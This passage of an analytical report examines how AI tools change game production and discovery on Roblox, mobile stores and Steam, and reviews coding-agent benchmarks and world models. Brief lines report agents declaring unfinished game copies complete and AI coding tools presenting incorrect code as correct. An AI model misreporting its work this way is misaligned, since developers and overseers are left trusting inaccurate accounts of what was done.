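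The typical creator in the cash-out programme earns very little. In 2025 the programme had more than 35,000 members, and the median payment was $1,550. In the year to June 2026 it had more than 42,000 members, and the median was about $1,500. Even these members are relatively successful, since Roblox counts millions of people who sell something on the platform.

A top-earning "creator" may be a company, such as Twin Atlas, a studio of 100 people, so the averages overstate what individuals earn. But newcomers do succeed. An anonymous 16-year-old made Grow a Garden and sold it to a studio, and the game brought in $150 million in a year, according to FutureParty. A group of young developers launched Steal a Brainrot after four months' work, and in September 2025 it had 25 million people playing at once.

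Playing time has become less concentrated. The ten most popular games accounted for about 20% of hours in the second quarter of 2026, down from 30% three years earlier. Recommendations seem to be spreading players over more games, though most of the money still goes to a small group of makers.

### Games from a prompt

Roblox has been adding AI to Studio for several years. Its Assistant writes scripts and does repetitive editing, and its Cube model makes 3D objects from text. Cube can also make objects that function, so a player can, for example, describe a car and then drive it in a race.

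By mid-2026 creators were generating more than 60,000 3D objects a day with Cube, but only about 1,400 games used any Cube-made objects on a given day. Roblox surveyed several thousand creators who develop with AI, and 95% said it helped them release games or updates faster. Nearly half of those put the gain at over 50%. The survey presumably missed people who found the tools useless, because they would have stopped using them.

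Build, which Roblox announced in July 2026, lets users make games without Studio. They describe a game in the phone app, and AI models write the code and set up the rules. It launched in New Zealand for people aged nine and over, and later expanded to Singapore, Serbia and Thailand. By the end of October, its 500,000 users had published more than 70,000 games. Steam, by comparison, added about 14,300 games in all of 2023.

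Build has clearly increased output, even in four fairly small markets. It has also drawn in people who might never have opened Studio, with about one game published for every seven users. Most of these games will presumably attract few players, but David Baszucki, Roblox's chief executive, told shareholders in October that two of the quarter's hits, Break and Steal an Egg and Huss Valley, were "created almost entirely with AI". So AI can already do most of the production work on a popular Roblox game, though that is a lower standard than making a game people would pay for on Steam.

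The evidence on earnings is weaker. The top creators' big gains in 2025 came before Build existed, in a year when bookings rose by 55%. In the third quarter of 2026, as AI-made games multiplied, bookings fell by 12% from a year earlier and daily users by 9%. AI probably did not cause the fall, since 2025 was an exceptional year and new age checks put some users off. But the extra games were competing for less money. The free-entry model predicts this for makers, and the slight drop in the median payment as the programme grew is consistent with it.

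Baszucki thinks that once anyone can make a game, distribution and discovery matter most (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%*). Roblox sells distribution, so he has an interest in saying this, but the payout figures support him. Roblox had made games very cheap to produce long before Build, and attention already separated the top thousand from everyone else.

### Meccha Chameleon and its copies

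Meccha Chameleon is a $6 hide-and-seek game in which players paint their bodies to match the scenery. Its two developers released it only on Steam, where it sold 15 million copies in its first month and peaked at just over 340,000 concurrent players. Imitations appeared on Roblox and Fortnite almost immediately.

Carpenter (2026) reports in *More People Are Playing Meccha Chameleon Knock-Offs Than The Original* that by mid-July 2026, Meccha Chameleon was down to around 100,000 concurrent players, fewer than its Roblox copies had combined. [BACKROOMS] Chameleon! had nearly 50,000, Paint or Seek had 37,000, and more than a dozen others were much smaller. The copies took only three weeks to overtake the original, according to GamesRadar+'s *Roblox clones of Meccha Chameleon have more players than the original*.

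The copies were free and ran on phones. Their makers sold coins that players could spend on tools, such as an eyedropper for matching colours. Carpenter points out that many of the children playing them may not have known the original existed.

The player counts probably exaggerate the harm, because they compare a paid PC game past its peak with free games on a platform that more than 100 million accounts use every day. Some of the players may also have been bots. Roblox's *Form 10-K* (2026) warns that people use bots to make games look more popular, though nobody has shown that this happened here. Many of the real players had no PC to play the original on, or no way to pay for it. The original kept selling and had reached 20 million copies by September, according to PlayGround.ru's *Эксперты объяснили феномен успеха Meccha Chameleon*, whose headline credits Roblox's culture for the strong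 sales.

Less famous games have less protection. Librarian: Tidy Up the Arcane Library had sold a million copies on Steam, but in July it had just over 7,000 people playing, while a Roblox version, Clean the Library, had 26,000. This kind of copying didn't start with AI. In 2025 Aggro Crab, one of the studios behind the climbing game Peak, said it would rather people pirated Peak than played a Roblox imitation.

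Games are copied quickly on Roblox because of how the platform works. Publishing is instant and free, so a copy can go up while its subject is still in the news. The recommendation system measures whether people play, stay and spend, and a good copy does well on all three. Roblox takes its share whether people spend money on the original or the copy. Copyright protects a game's code, art and text, but not the idea of hiding by painting yourself, so it is hard to stop a copier who remakes everything from scratch. Carpenter found it unclear whether such games break Roblox's rules.

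Borrowing has good effects too. Minecraft took its digging and block-building from a 2009 game called Infiniminer, and Skyblock and Bed Wars spread because hundreds of servers made their own versions. Roblox players got a free version of Meccha Chameleon that they could play with their friends. A ban on borrowing game ideas would have prevented much of what these platforms did well.

Copying becomes a failure when people stop making originals because copiers take most of the reward. Roblox seems to think it has too few new ideas, since it pays a higher rate for novel games and in 2026 chose 26 teams to mentor in making them. But by "novel" it means different from classic Roblox games, and its priorities include shooters, role-playing and sports games. A competent imitation of a console shooter might fit that description better than an original obstacle course.

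The two makers of Meccha Chameleon were lucky to have sold millions of copies before the imitations caught up. A game that is not yet on sale has no such lead. 稲川 (2026) reports in *SNSでバズった「壁をパンチして脱出するゲーム」発表の翌日、そっくり作品がRobloxに登場* that a developer posted a sample video of a game about escaping by punching through walls in October 2026, and several lookalikes were on Roblox the next day. Some people responded that developers should stop showing their ideas in public, but small teams would then lose one of their few sources of free publicity. In *Fighting in the Clone Wars With Sloppy Forgeries*, Klepek (2026) describes the same fear of showing ideas in public among developers who sell on Steam.

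## Mobile app stores: when being found costs more than making the game

Advertising is optional for makers on Roblox, but on phones it has become the main way for developers to find players for a new game. It can easily cost more than making the game.

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 with 500 apps, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, and Google followed that October with the store now called Google Play. Entry has been cheap from the start, with Apple charging developers $99 a year and Google charging $25 once. The audience is also far larger than Steam's. Mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* (2026) cites a forecast that 2.31 billion people will play games on Android devices this year and 795 million on Apple's, compared with 401 million on Steam.

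### How prices fell to zero

Sega charged $9.99 for Super Monkey Ball when the App Store opened. The store ranked paid games by sales, so a developer who cut the price to 99 cents could climb the chart and often earn more overall from the extra sales. Rivals then cut their prices too. In October 2009 Apple allowed free apps to sell extras inside the app, and after that developers found it hard to charge even 99 cents.

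Nearly all big mobile games are now free to download and earn money from ads and from selling extras to a small share of players. PocketGamer.biz's *Only 2,500 of 190,000 mobile games* (2026) summarises the advertising company Moloco's study of 55 launches. In games that depend on big spenders, the top 5% of paying players supplied 81% of revenue by the tenth month.

### A boom, a decline and a second boom

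The table shows the number of new App Store apps of all kinds. The first column comes from Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025). The second combines figures from Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (2026), TweakTown (2026) and Sellers's *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (2026). Most of these figures originally come from the research firm Sensor Tower.

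| Year | First count | Second count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | over 1 million | 890,000 |
| 2017 | 731,000 | |
| 2018 | 474,000 | |
| 2020 | 491,000 | |
| 2023 | 424,000 | |
| 2024 | 448,000 | about 460,000 |
| 2025 | 557,000 | about 600,000 |
| First half of 2026 | | about 560,000 |

The number of new apps halved between 2016 and 2018, even though game engines were free and still improving. Appfigures thinks crowding discouraged developers. Apple also caused some of the decline by starting to remove old apps in late 2016 and tightening its rules on near-identical ones in 2017. In a market that anyone can enter, new releases would fall like this if the cost of finding players rose faster than the cost of making an app fell.

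Games were a large part of the recent growth. The research firm AppMagic counts more than 1.4 million releases on the two stores in 2025, up 25% in a year, with games rising from 63% to 72% of the total. These figures imply that the number of new games grew by about 40%, while the number of other new apps fell slightly. The growth rate is approximate because the shares cover only the releases that AppMagic has classified.

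### Who gets the downloads and the money

Moloco counted 190,000 new mobile games in 2025, of which about 1.3% passed 500,000 downloads in their first year. AppMagic's figures imply about a million new games that year, so the two firms must define a new game differently. AppMagic also finds that only about 10% of releases draw any real attention, and that many get few or no installs.

Revenue is even more concentrated. The top ten mobile games took in $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mobilegamer.biz. Its *Data digest* (23 September 2026) reports that players spent $6.57 billion on all mobile games in August. If August was typical of the quarter, those ten games took about a fifth of the revenue.

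By early November, 158 of the games released in 2026 had earned $1 million from in-game purchases. If games were still coming out at the 2025 rate, that is between one in 1,000 and one in 5,000, depending on which count of releases is right. The figure excludes ad income, so it understates how well simple games do.

### What a player costs

Developers judge their advertising by two numbers. Cost per install is what they spend on ads divided by the number of people who install the game as a result. Lifetime value is the average amount a player brings in over the whole time they play, after the store's cut. Advertising is profitable only if lifetime value is higher than cost per install.

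Suppose someone uses AI to make a puzzle game in a weekend for almost nothing. (The prices in this example are invented.) The average player opens the game on four days, and the ads in it earn 5 cents a day, or 20 cents in all. Two percent of players also pay $2.99 to remove the ads, and the developer keeps $2.54 of each payment after a 15% store fee. That adds about 5 cents per player, so the lifetime value, or the average amount the developer earns from each player, is about 25 cents.

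If each install costs 60 cents, 100,000 players cost $60,000 and bring in $25,000. Other people will find the game without seeing an ad. The measurement company Adjust now counts 3.33 paid installs worldwide for every unpaid one, up from 2.07 (PocketGamer.biz, *Mobile accounts for 55% of total games revenue in 2025*, 2026). At that ratio, the developer gets about 30,000 more players for free, and revenue rises to $32,500. Even if the game cost nothing to make, the developer still loses $27,500.

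Buying more ads would only increase the loss. To break even, the developer would need the average player to come back on just over eight days instead of four, which depends on how good the game is.

Developers bid for advertising space in auctions, which set the price of an install. A company whose players bring in $1 each can bid up to $1 for an install, which the maker of the weekend puzzle game can't match. If AI lets thousands more people make puzzle games and they spend the money it saves them on ads, they will bid the price up further, and much of that money will go to the companies that sell the ads. Google's AdMob network had 33% of the market for ads inside apps in 2025, according to gamedevreports, in *Sensor Tower*, and Apple sells ads in App Store search results. Both companies, like Roblox, can profit when more games compete for attention.

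AI has also made ads cheaper to produce. AppMagic finds that 56% of the 100 highest-earning mobile games used AI to produce ads in 2025. The seven breakout hits in Moloco's study averaged 93 different ads each, compared with 37 for the other launches. One person with an image generator can now make 93 ads, but still has to pay to show them.

### Flappy Bird and games made in a week

Some mobile games cost almost nothing to make long before generative AI. Dong Nguyen, a developer in Hanoi, made Flappy Bird in a few days in 2013. The player taps the screen to keep a bird in the air and steer it between pipes. In January 2014 the game reached the top of the App Store's free chart, and it reportedly earned $50,000 a day from ads. Nguyen withdrew it in February, saying it had become addictive.

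Developers were already copying Flappy Bird in large numbers. In March 2014 the site Pocket Gamer counted about 60 new copies on the App Store in a single day. Apple and Google reportedly began rejecting games with "flappy" in the title. A few copies climbed the charts in the weeks after the original disappeared, but most presumably found hardly any players, since anyone searching for the game saw a long list of near-identical ones. The copies tapered off when people lost interest in Flappy Bird.

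From about 2017, publishers such as the French company Voodoo routinely produced games this way. They released "hyper-casual" games, which players can understand in seconds and which earn most of their money from ads. An outside studio would build a rough version in a week or two. The publisher then spent a few hundred dollars on ads to measure the cost per install and the share of players who came back the next day. If either number was poor, the studio dropped the idea and started another.

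This approach worked because installs could be very cheap. If the weekend puzzle game cost 20 cents per install instead of 60, it would make a profit of 5 cents on each paid install, or $500,000 on ten million. The tests let publishers try many ideas and pay for large campaigns only when they expected a profit.

Attracting players through ads became harder as more publishers bid for the same people. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, which made it harder to aim ads at likely players. Many publishers moved to games with more depth and more to buy. Some old hits have lasted, and Mobilegamer.biz reports that Voodoo's eight-year-old Paper.io 2 was back in a top-five chart in August 2026.

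Hyper-casual games are probably the closest precedent for AI's effect on production costs. Studios could make a game in a week, but so could their competitors, so they depended on publishers with the money and data to attract players through advertising. Fast production also hurt developers who worked slowly. Ben Esposito spent about six years on Donut County, in which the player moves a hole that swallows everything in its path. Voodoo released Hole.io, which used the same idea, two months before Donut County came out.

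### What the stores refuse

Apple reviews every app before it goes on sale. Valve's staff mostly check whether a game on Steam works, but Apple judges more than that. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers to come up with their own ideas, forbids uploading many versions of the same app, and restricts apps built from commercial templates. In 2024 it rejected more than 320,000 submissions as spam, copies or misleading, according to *The App Store is booming again, and AI may be why*.

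Some developers show reviewers one app and turn it into another after approval. Apple removed or rejected more than 17,000 apps for this in 2024. *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple revised its guidelines again in October 2026 to deal with deception during review.

Google has relied more on removing apps after they go on sale. In 2024 it tightened its rules against apps that do almost nothing, such as one that displays a single wallpaper. Google Play shrank from about 3.4 million apps at the start of that year to about 1.8 million in April 2025. Mobile game downloads across the two stores still rose by 4.6% in 2025, so probably not many people missed the apps Google removed.

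Google also requires developers with new personal accounts to find 12 people to test an app for 14 days before its release. An established studio can do this easily, but it is an obstacle for someone who wants to upload a new game every day. The rule delayed one of the apps in Caddora's *Seventeen store rejections in three months* (2026), a log kept by one developer who works with AI coding tools. Seven of the developer's 13 rejections from Apple's App Store concerned the name, words or pictures in the store listing.

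### The queue at Apple

Monthly submissions to the App Store rose from 46,889 in March 2025 to 117,648 in July 2026, and those to Google Play from 46,136 to 111,047, according to a Google manager cited by Mobilegamer.biz. AI coding tools are the most likely cause. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) points out that releases surged at the end of 2025, just as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which was much better at coding. Appfigures also credits subscriptions and free publicity on TikTok, but neither was new in 2025.

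Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood* (2026) reports small game studios' claims that Apple now takes weeks to approve a new game, while Apple says its average is 1.5 days. Both may be true. Apple processes about 378,000 submissions a week, so new apps are probably well under a tenth of the total, and the rest are mostly updates. Apple also says it has given updates to existing apps priority. The average could therefore stay low while new games wait for weeks.

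That helps companies with established games. One mid-sized studio had seen no change in how quickly Apple approved updates to its five-year-old game, but the head of a small studio complained that Apple had flagged the studio's games as spam or copies because of generic mechanics or art style. A reviewer facing hundreds of similar puzzle games will sometimes reject a legitimate one, and the delay hurts small developers most.

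Apple has also acted against some apps that make other apps. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe coding apps from publishing updates* says that in March 2026 Apple blocked updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode, until they made changes. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) records that Apple removed a third, Anything, later that month, and that its co-founder said people had used it to publish thousands of apps.

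Apple cited an old rule against apps that run code to change what they or other apps do, and said it was not singling out vibe coding. The rule is clearly meant to stop apps from running new code that no reviewer has seen. But people can still use the same AI tools on a computer and submit the result, so the rule can't have done much to shorten the review queue.

### Did anyone play the extra games?

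The number of new apps on the App Store doubled in the first half of 2026, but downloads grew by only 2% (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Spending on games grew by 0.2% in 2025, according to AppMagic. Dubach, in *Where mobile money goes now*, cites Sensor Tower's total of $81.8 billion for that year and says that mobile games have been flat since their peak in 2021.

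In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed each month's new apps for three months and used the number of ratings to estimate how many people used them. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps together drew no more ratings than before. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

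Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not helped users find a better match for their tastes. That may be too strong. Sensor Tower's figures imply about 43,000 new apps a month in early 2025 and 79,000 a year later. If 21% of the first group and 14% of the second reached ten ratings, the number reaching that mark rose from about 9,000 a month to 11,000. More apps found a small audience, though they shared the same total audience.

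The study covers all apps, not just games, and its data cannot show whether people ignored the new apps because they were bad or because nobody saw them. The difference matters because better AI models could fix bad games but would not give players more time or make ads cheaper. The data also end in early 2026, when many people using coding agents had only just started.

Some mobile developers may look for players on other platforms. Ilya Eremeev, a games investor quoted by AppMagic, thinks generic new games are unlikely to succeed on phones, and recommends Steam to small teams because original games are easier to discover there.

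## AI tools and coding agents that build whole games

Most developers who use AI use it for one part of making a game, such as producing art, writing dialogue or fixing a difficult bug. They still put the game together themselves, which takes months. Others give a coding agent a description and let it build the whole game. If that worked reliably, a game would cost a few dollars and take an afternoon to make, and labour would no longer limit how many games are released.

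### Help with parts of a game

An image model can draw a convincing knight in seconds, but a game needs the same knight walking, attacking and dying, from several sides and in the same style as everything around it. Somebody still has to choose the pictures, correct them and make them match. AI speech is further along. For its 2025 shooter ARC Raiders, Embark Studios paid actors for recordings, then used text-to-speech software trained on their voices to produce extra lines.

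Language models can make it cheaper to translate a game. If a translator charges a hypothetical 12 cents a word, translating 50,000 words of dialogue costs $6,000 for one language, or $30,000 for five. A language model can draft all five for perhaps $10, but a speaker of each language should still check the jokes and whether the new text fits on the buttons.

The two-person budget in the first section doesn't include translators or voice actors, because teams that small usually do without them. AI lets such a team sell a game in Japan and Brazil that would otherwise have come out only in English, but it doesn't save the team any money on translation or voice acting.

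Planning is a similar case. The production plans that Madanamootoo and Alla measured took an AI about five minutes and cost less than a dollar each. They estimated that a human producer would cost $2,400 to $4,800, but they assumed one to two weeks' work at an average American wage of $59.40 an hour and didn't time anyone. The average plan divided a project into about 16 large pieces of work and 59 smaller tasks, which is a lot for a person to write out but not obviously two weeks' work.

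The logs end with the plan, so they don't record whether anyone followed it, finished the game or sold a copy. Madanamootoo and Alla report that new students on the platform can produce a professional-looking plan on their first day, but can't yet reliably tell a good plan from one that is only plausible.

Code is the largest item in the two-person budget, so AI could save more there, but mistakes are easy to miss. Fiksdahl (2026), in *Fix Stories*, describes how Mert Eker made the football puzzle game Futbolle alone with AI coding tools. Eker worked faster with them, but they also introduced silent failures, bad data and incorrect code that the tools presented as correct. A wrong puzzle answer doesn't crash the game, so it can go unnoticed until a player complains.

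Only 36% of respondents used AI tools in their work, according to the results that Madanamootoo and Alla reproduce from the Game Developers Conference's 2026 survey of more than 2,300 industry professionals. The figure was 58% at publishers and at marketing and support firms, but 30% among studios' production staff. Use was also higher among managers (47%) than among junior employees (29%).

Opinion has also turned against AI. In the same survey, 52% said generative AI was harming the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. Only 7% called the effect positive. Artists were the most negative (64%), but 59% of programmers agreed.

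These answers are weak evidence about whether the tools save time, because the question was about the industry. A programmer can save an hour a day and still expect to lose their job, and studios cut about 44,000 jobs between 2022 and 2025. The survey also predates the strongest models tested below.

### How an agent turns a brief into a game

*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents two hours to build a complete small game in the Godot engine from a written brief. One brief describes a dark-fantasy battle game in which the player moves a small squad around a grid, fights a larger enemy force and loses any unit that dies.

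The agent begins with a project file, which specifies the game's name, window size and opening scene. It then writes the scenes, which Godot stores as text files listing the objects on the screen and their positions, so a language model can write them without clicking through an editor. The battle game might have separate scenes for the title screen, the battlefield and the result.

Scripts control what the objects do. For the squad, the agent writes code that stores each unit's health, works out which squares the unit can reach, highlights them when the player clicks on it and ignores clicks anywhere else. Another script moves the enemies when the player ends the turn.

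Luo and colleagues gave the agent a library of free characters, tiles and fonts. It copies the ones it uses into the project, so it doesn't have to draw anything. Outside a test, a developer could buy art or generate it with an image model.

Next, the agent runs the game. It first starts Godot briefly without a window to expose errors such as a missing file or a misspelt command. Many faults, such as a knight standing half a square off the grid, produce no error message. The agent therefore takes a screenshot, compares it with the brief, edits the script and runs the game again. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, found and corrected misplaced units and missing highlights this way.

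Luo and colleagues think looking at the screen helps agents, and the Kimi example supports this. But an agent that looks more often doesn't necessarily make better games. Kimi took about 21 screenshots per game and scored 30.65%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about two and scored 39.49%.

The agent's last task in the test is to write short sequences of clicks and key presses that show the game working. The test software replays them and records a video, and another AI model scores the video against a checklist that the agent never saw. A developer at home would instead play the game and tell the agent what to change.

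### GameCraft-Bench: 140 games from briefs

The briefs cover 140 games in 15 genres, from platformers to visual novels. The score for each game is

Score = B × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A).

B is 1 if the game launches and at least one demonstration works, and 0 otherwise. M covers the basic mechanics, D the depth of content, V how clearly the screen shows what is happening, and A the art and presentation. Luo and colleagues gave depth and art more weight because they wanted complete games rather than prototypes.

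Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 41.46%. It scored 55% on mechanics, 39% on depth, 43% on clarity and 37% on art. The agents usually produced a recognisable game, but it often had too little content and looked unfinished. In the battle game, for example, the mechanics might work well for one fight, but the brief asked for several battlefields.

Full marks required work good enough to publish, so a score of 41% does not mean that 41% of the games worked. Most of the stronger agents' games launched. A working feature made of plain coloured shapes could earn at most half marks. The lowest score, 2.15% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a poor measure of its games because it often failed to supply demonstrations in the right form.

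On a small sample of Kimi's games, the AI judge gave an average score of 26%, slightly higher than the human markers' 23%. The test does not assess sound or whether a game is fun.

The seven models Luo and colleagues tested are now old. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released several stronger models since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### SWE-Game: building, finishing and repairing

In *SWE-Game*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly newer group of six models in September. They first built 41 Godot games, 17 of them in 3D, so that they knew exactly what each game should do. They then made 247 tasks from these games, including 83 bug repairs.

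An agent can draw a row of spikes correctly and still let the player walk through them unharmed. Test software therefore controls each game and checks inside the engine that touching the spikes reduces the player's health. Chen and colleagues found that such checks matched human verdicts on 100 games about 93% of the time, compared with 78% for an AI model that was given only video.

Anthropic's Opus 5 came first in every kind of task.

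| Task | Opus 5, out of 100 | Runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a game from a short brief | 50.38 | 39.01 (Grok 4.6) |
| Finish a partly built game | 54.06 | 43.10 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Build a game from a full design document | 59.68 | 52.67 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Move a game from Godot to Unity | 72.40 | 59.85 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| Repair a bug | 83.46 | 58.05 (GPT-5.6 Luna) |

The tasks are scored differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the agents did better when a person had already made more of the decisions. All six models scored lower when they had to write their own design document from a short brief than when they received a finished one. In a bug repair task, someone else has already built the whole game and noticed what is wrong with it.

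Opus 5's most common fault, at 37% of its problems, was leaving out something the brief required. GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, more often included a feature but got its logic wrong.

Opus 5's score of 50.38 probably understates how well its games worked. They scored 81 for playability but only 28 for mechanics. Some of the mechanics tests replay a player's inputs from the original game with the original timing. If the hero jumps a little higher in the new version, the same inputs can send it into a pit, even though a person would adjust within seconds.

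### GameRecreationBench: rebuilding a game by playing it

*GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, November 2026) tests much newer models and gives them no written brief. It is in effect a test of cloning, in which the agent plays an existing game using only the screen, keyboard and mouse, and then has to rebuild it in Godot. The test covers 100 open-source games, 48 of them in 3D, and an AI judge compares videos of the copies and the originals against more than 10,000 criteria.

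| Model | Score out of 100 | Computing cost per game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Astra | 55.12 | $30.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.67 | $40.92 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51.83 | $17.89 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 46.24 | $5.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 26.35 | $1.79 |

OpenAI and Anthropic now offer newer models than these, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The three tests also used different tasks, so the rise in best scores from 41 to 50 to 55 does not measure progress.

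The copies are much better at the start than later on. GPT-6-Astra earned 69.9% of the points for each game's opening and 45.7% for everything after it, mostly because later levels and modes were missing. The leading agents reached at most a quarter of the gameplay and rebuilt about 90% of what they reached. The longest single playthrough typically lasted between 21 seconds and two and a half minutes, depending on the model. In 691 of 700 attempts, the agent itself declared the copy finished.

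A human partner could fix much of this by telling the agent what happens on level five. A game's appearance is harder to fix, because the agents got it wrong even when they had seen it. They also scored 6 to 16 points lower on 3D games than on 2D ones.

Spending more helps less than the table suggests. Running GPT-6.1-Sol in Claude Code instead of OpenAI's own software raised its score to 51.53, at $6.41 a game. Trying several models on a hard game also doesn't help much, because the models tended to fail on the same games. Taking the best of all seven models' attempts at each game would raise the average only to about 60.

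### Agents alone and agents with people

*CEGame-Bench*, the test in *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026), checks games on five engines as a studio would, by playing them to the end, quitting and making sure the saved game still loads. Games that agents built alone reached their endings in only 16% of runs, while versions that engineers built with coding agents scored close to the maximum.

That comparison favours the engineers, since their versions were the reference for the test and they presumably kept working until everything passed. But it shows that the same kind of tool can contribute to a finished game when somebody keeps testing the game and having the tool continue. In the other benchmarks, the agent decides when it has finished, and it stops too early.

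None of these scores measures whether people would enjoy the games. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) comes closer. Its agents spend several hours making 3D browser games and have to find or create all the 3D models themselves. People then play games by different agents, without knowing which agent made which, and pick the one they prefer. But a player can prefer one of two dull games, so sales are a better test.

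### Games that people made with AI

The clearest commercial success so far is Slotbound, released on Steam on 13 November 2026. Players pull a slot machine's lever to recruit soldiers, who then fight automatically. Its developer, who goes by Optima Arch, had no programming background and made the game alone by vibe coding, according to gamek.vn's *Không biết lập trình, nhà phát triển này vẫn tung game* (2026).

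Optima Arch reported that Slotbound grossed $356,000 in its first 48 hours and nearly $1.33 million in its first week. GamesRadar+'s *A solo developer's first game made $1.3 million on Steam* reports that the game sold more than 200,000 copies in six days and that 91% of its reviews were positive. After Steam's usual 30% cut, about $930,000 of the first week's revenue remains, before tax and refunds. That is more than 11 times the cost of a year of one person's labour, which is $81,000 at the rate in the two-person budget. Optima Arch has not said what the AI tools cost.

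Slotbound took many months to make. もぐ水 (2026), in *『スロットバウンド*, puts the work at about eight months, while the developer says it began just over a year before release. Both can be right, because PlayGround.ru's *Разработчик без опыта в геймдеве создал на ИИ успешный азартный рогалик Slotbound* counts eight months up to a free demo in July, after which the developer spent four months improving and promoting the game.

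Without AI, Optima Arch would have needed a programmer or years of learning to program. Optima Arch still designed, tested and published the game, which included directing the AI, posting about the game on Reddit, putting out the demo and fixing bugs after release. A person who works this way releases about one game a year, much as a small team with an ordinary engine does. If Slotbound is typical of good vibe-coded games, AI will bring many more developers into the market, but they won't each release hundreds of games.

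It may not be typical. Reporters write about the one newcomer who earns a million dollars, not about the many who earn nothing.

A much faster project earned money because its maker already had an audience. In February 2025 Pieter Levels, an experienced programmer with several hundred thousand followers on X, used AI to make the first version of a simple browser flight simulator in about three hours. He sold advertising inside the game and within weeks reported income at a rate of $1 million a year. Many others could have made a similar game that month, but few had a free way to show it to so many people.

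Short experiments by professionals are harder to interpret. Yuji Horii made his game in half an hour, but he had been designing games for more than 40 years and was not trying to sell this one. In November 2026, 54 developers spent 24 hours making games in Busan with tools from Unity and OpenAI, and three of the results were shown at G-STAR, a South Korean games fair. Unity had picked the 54 from about 500 applicants, according to Indie Tooling's *What Unity's 24-hour AI jam teams really leaned on* (2026). People were finishing small games in a weekend long before generative AI, so finishing one in 24 hours doesn't by itself show how much time the tools saved.

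### What companies predicted and what they released

In February 2026 Unity's Matt Bromberg told investors to expect full casual games from a prompt, but Spark, which the company launched in October, makes only prototypes.

Google Labs has opened Pillowfort, a free browser tool that turns written prompts and sketches into 2D and 3D game prototypes (Indie Tooling, *Google's Pillowfort builds game prototypes you can export*, 2026). It is available in seven countries, and users can export their prototypes and keep working on them elsewhere. Ramen has launched Aura 1.0, an agent for people who already develop in Unity or Unreal (Takahashi, *Ramen launches Aura 1.0 to push agentic AI in game development*, 2026).

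A prototype is useful to someone who wants to test an idea before spending a year on it. A developer can try ten ideas in the time one used to take and drop the nine that aren't fun, much as hyper-casual mobile studios did. That may improve games without adding many to the stores.

Roblox has come closest to offering games from a prompt. It has its Build tool, and its chief executive credits two hits on the platform almost entirely to AI. Roblox makes the agent's job much easier because it already supplies the characters, controls, multiplayer servers and many people looking for something to play. Its games are also free to try, so a player who gets bored after five minutes has lost very little.

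Agents that build a good opening and not much else suit that market and free phone games. They suit Steam less well, because a buyer there can play for almost two hours and still get a refund. In June, Tim Sweeney said that nobody expects a prompt-to-game tool to work soon. That still looks about right for games people would pay $10 for, but it was already out of date by October for small free ones.

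## World models: scenes generated as the player moves

A coding agent writes ordinary files, and anyone with a copy can run the game for almost nothing. A world model instead generates the picture on the screen many times a second while somebody is playing, and it needs powerful computers the whole time.

### From one frame to the next

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Genie, the best-known series of world models. It trains them on large amounts of video, from which they learn what usually happens next: for example, that a building looks larger as the camera approaches and that a person who jumps comes down again. Google DeepMind (2024) says Genie 2 can simulate the consequences of any action, such as jumping or swimming.

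Suppose a player types "a ruined castle on a hill at dusk", and Genie generates a first frame. The player holds down the key for walking forward. Genie takes the description, the recent frames and the key press, and generates a frame in which the castle is slightly larger. It adds this frame to the recent ones and starts on the next. At 24 frames a second, it has to deliver one every 42 milliseconds. In symbols:

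next frame ~ P(frame | description, last k frames, player's input)

P gives the probability of each possible frame, and "~" means that the model picks one at random, choosing likely frames more often. Looking back over more frames takes more computing, so k is limited. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that this visual memory lasts up to a minute, or 1,440 frames. If the player looks away from a square tower and back half a minute later, Genie can still use the frames that showed it. After five minutes, Genie relies mostly on the description and may well draw a round tower instead.

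Mistakes also build up, because each frame becomes part of the input for later ones. Suppose every frame had a one in 10,000 chance of adding a visible mistake. The player would have a 25% chance of seeing at least one in two minutes, and would see eight or nine in an hour, on average.

This is only an outline. DeepMind hasn't published enough about how its newest model represents a scene internally to fill in the rest.

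### A door that stays locked

An engine stores facts about the world and applies fixed rules to them. In the RPG Maker game described earlier, the cave door stays locked until the player has the key, even if they spend three hours elsewhere. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) uses a locked door to explain why a world model can't yet replace an engine. The engine has a record of the lock, while the world model must generate the door again when the player returns.

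Saving a game means writing those facts to a file. A world model could store its recent frames instead, but anything older would be lost. Genie 4, the current version, doesn't offer even that. Users can't return to a session once it ends, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (凤凰网, 2026).

Keeping score is also awkward because a world model outputs only pictures and sound. A developer can count points in ordinary code, but that code needs a signal when the player hits the target. DeepMind had a similar problem when it had an AI agent called SIMA pursue goals in Genie 3's worlds. Genie 3 generated the results of the agent's movements but was not given the goals. A second AI model could watch the screen and keep score, but players would not tolerate many mistakes.

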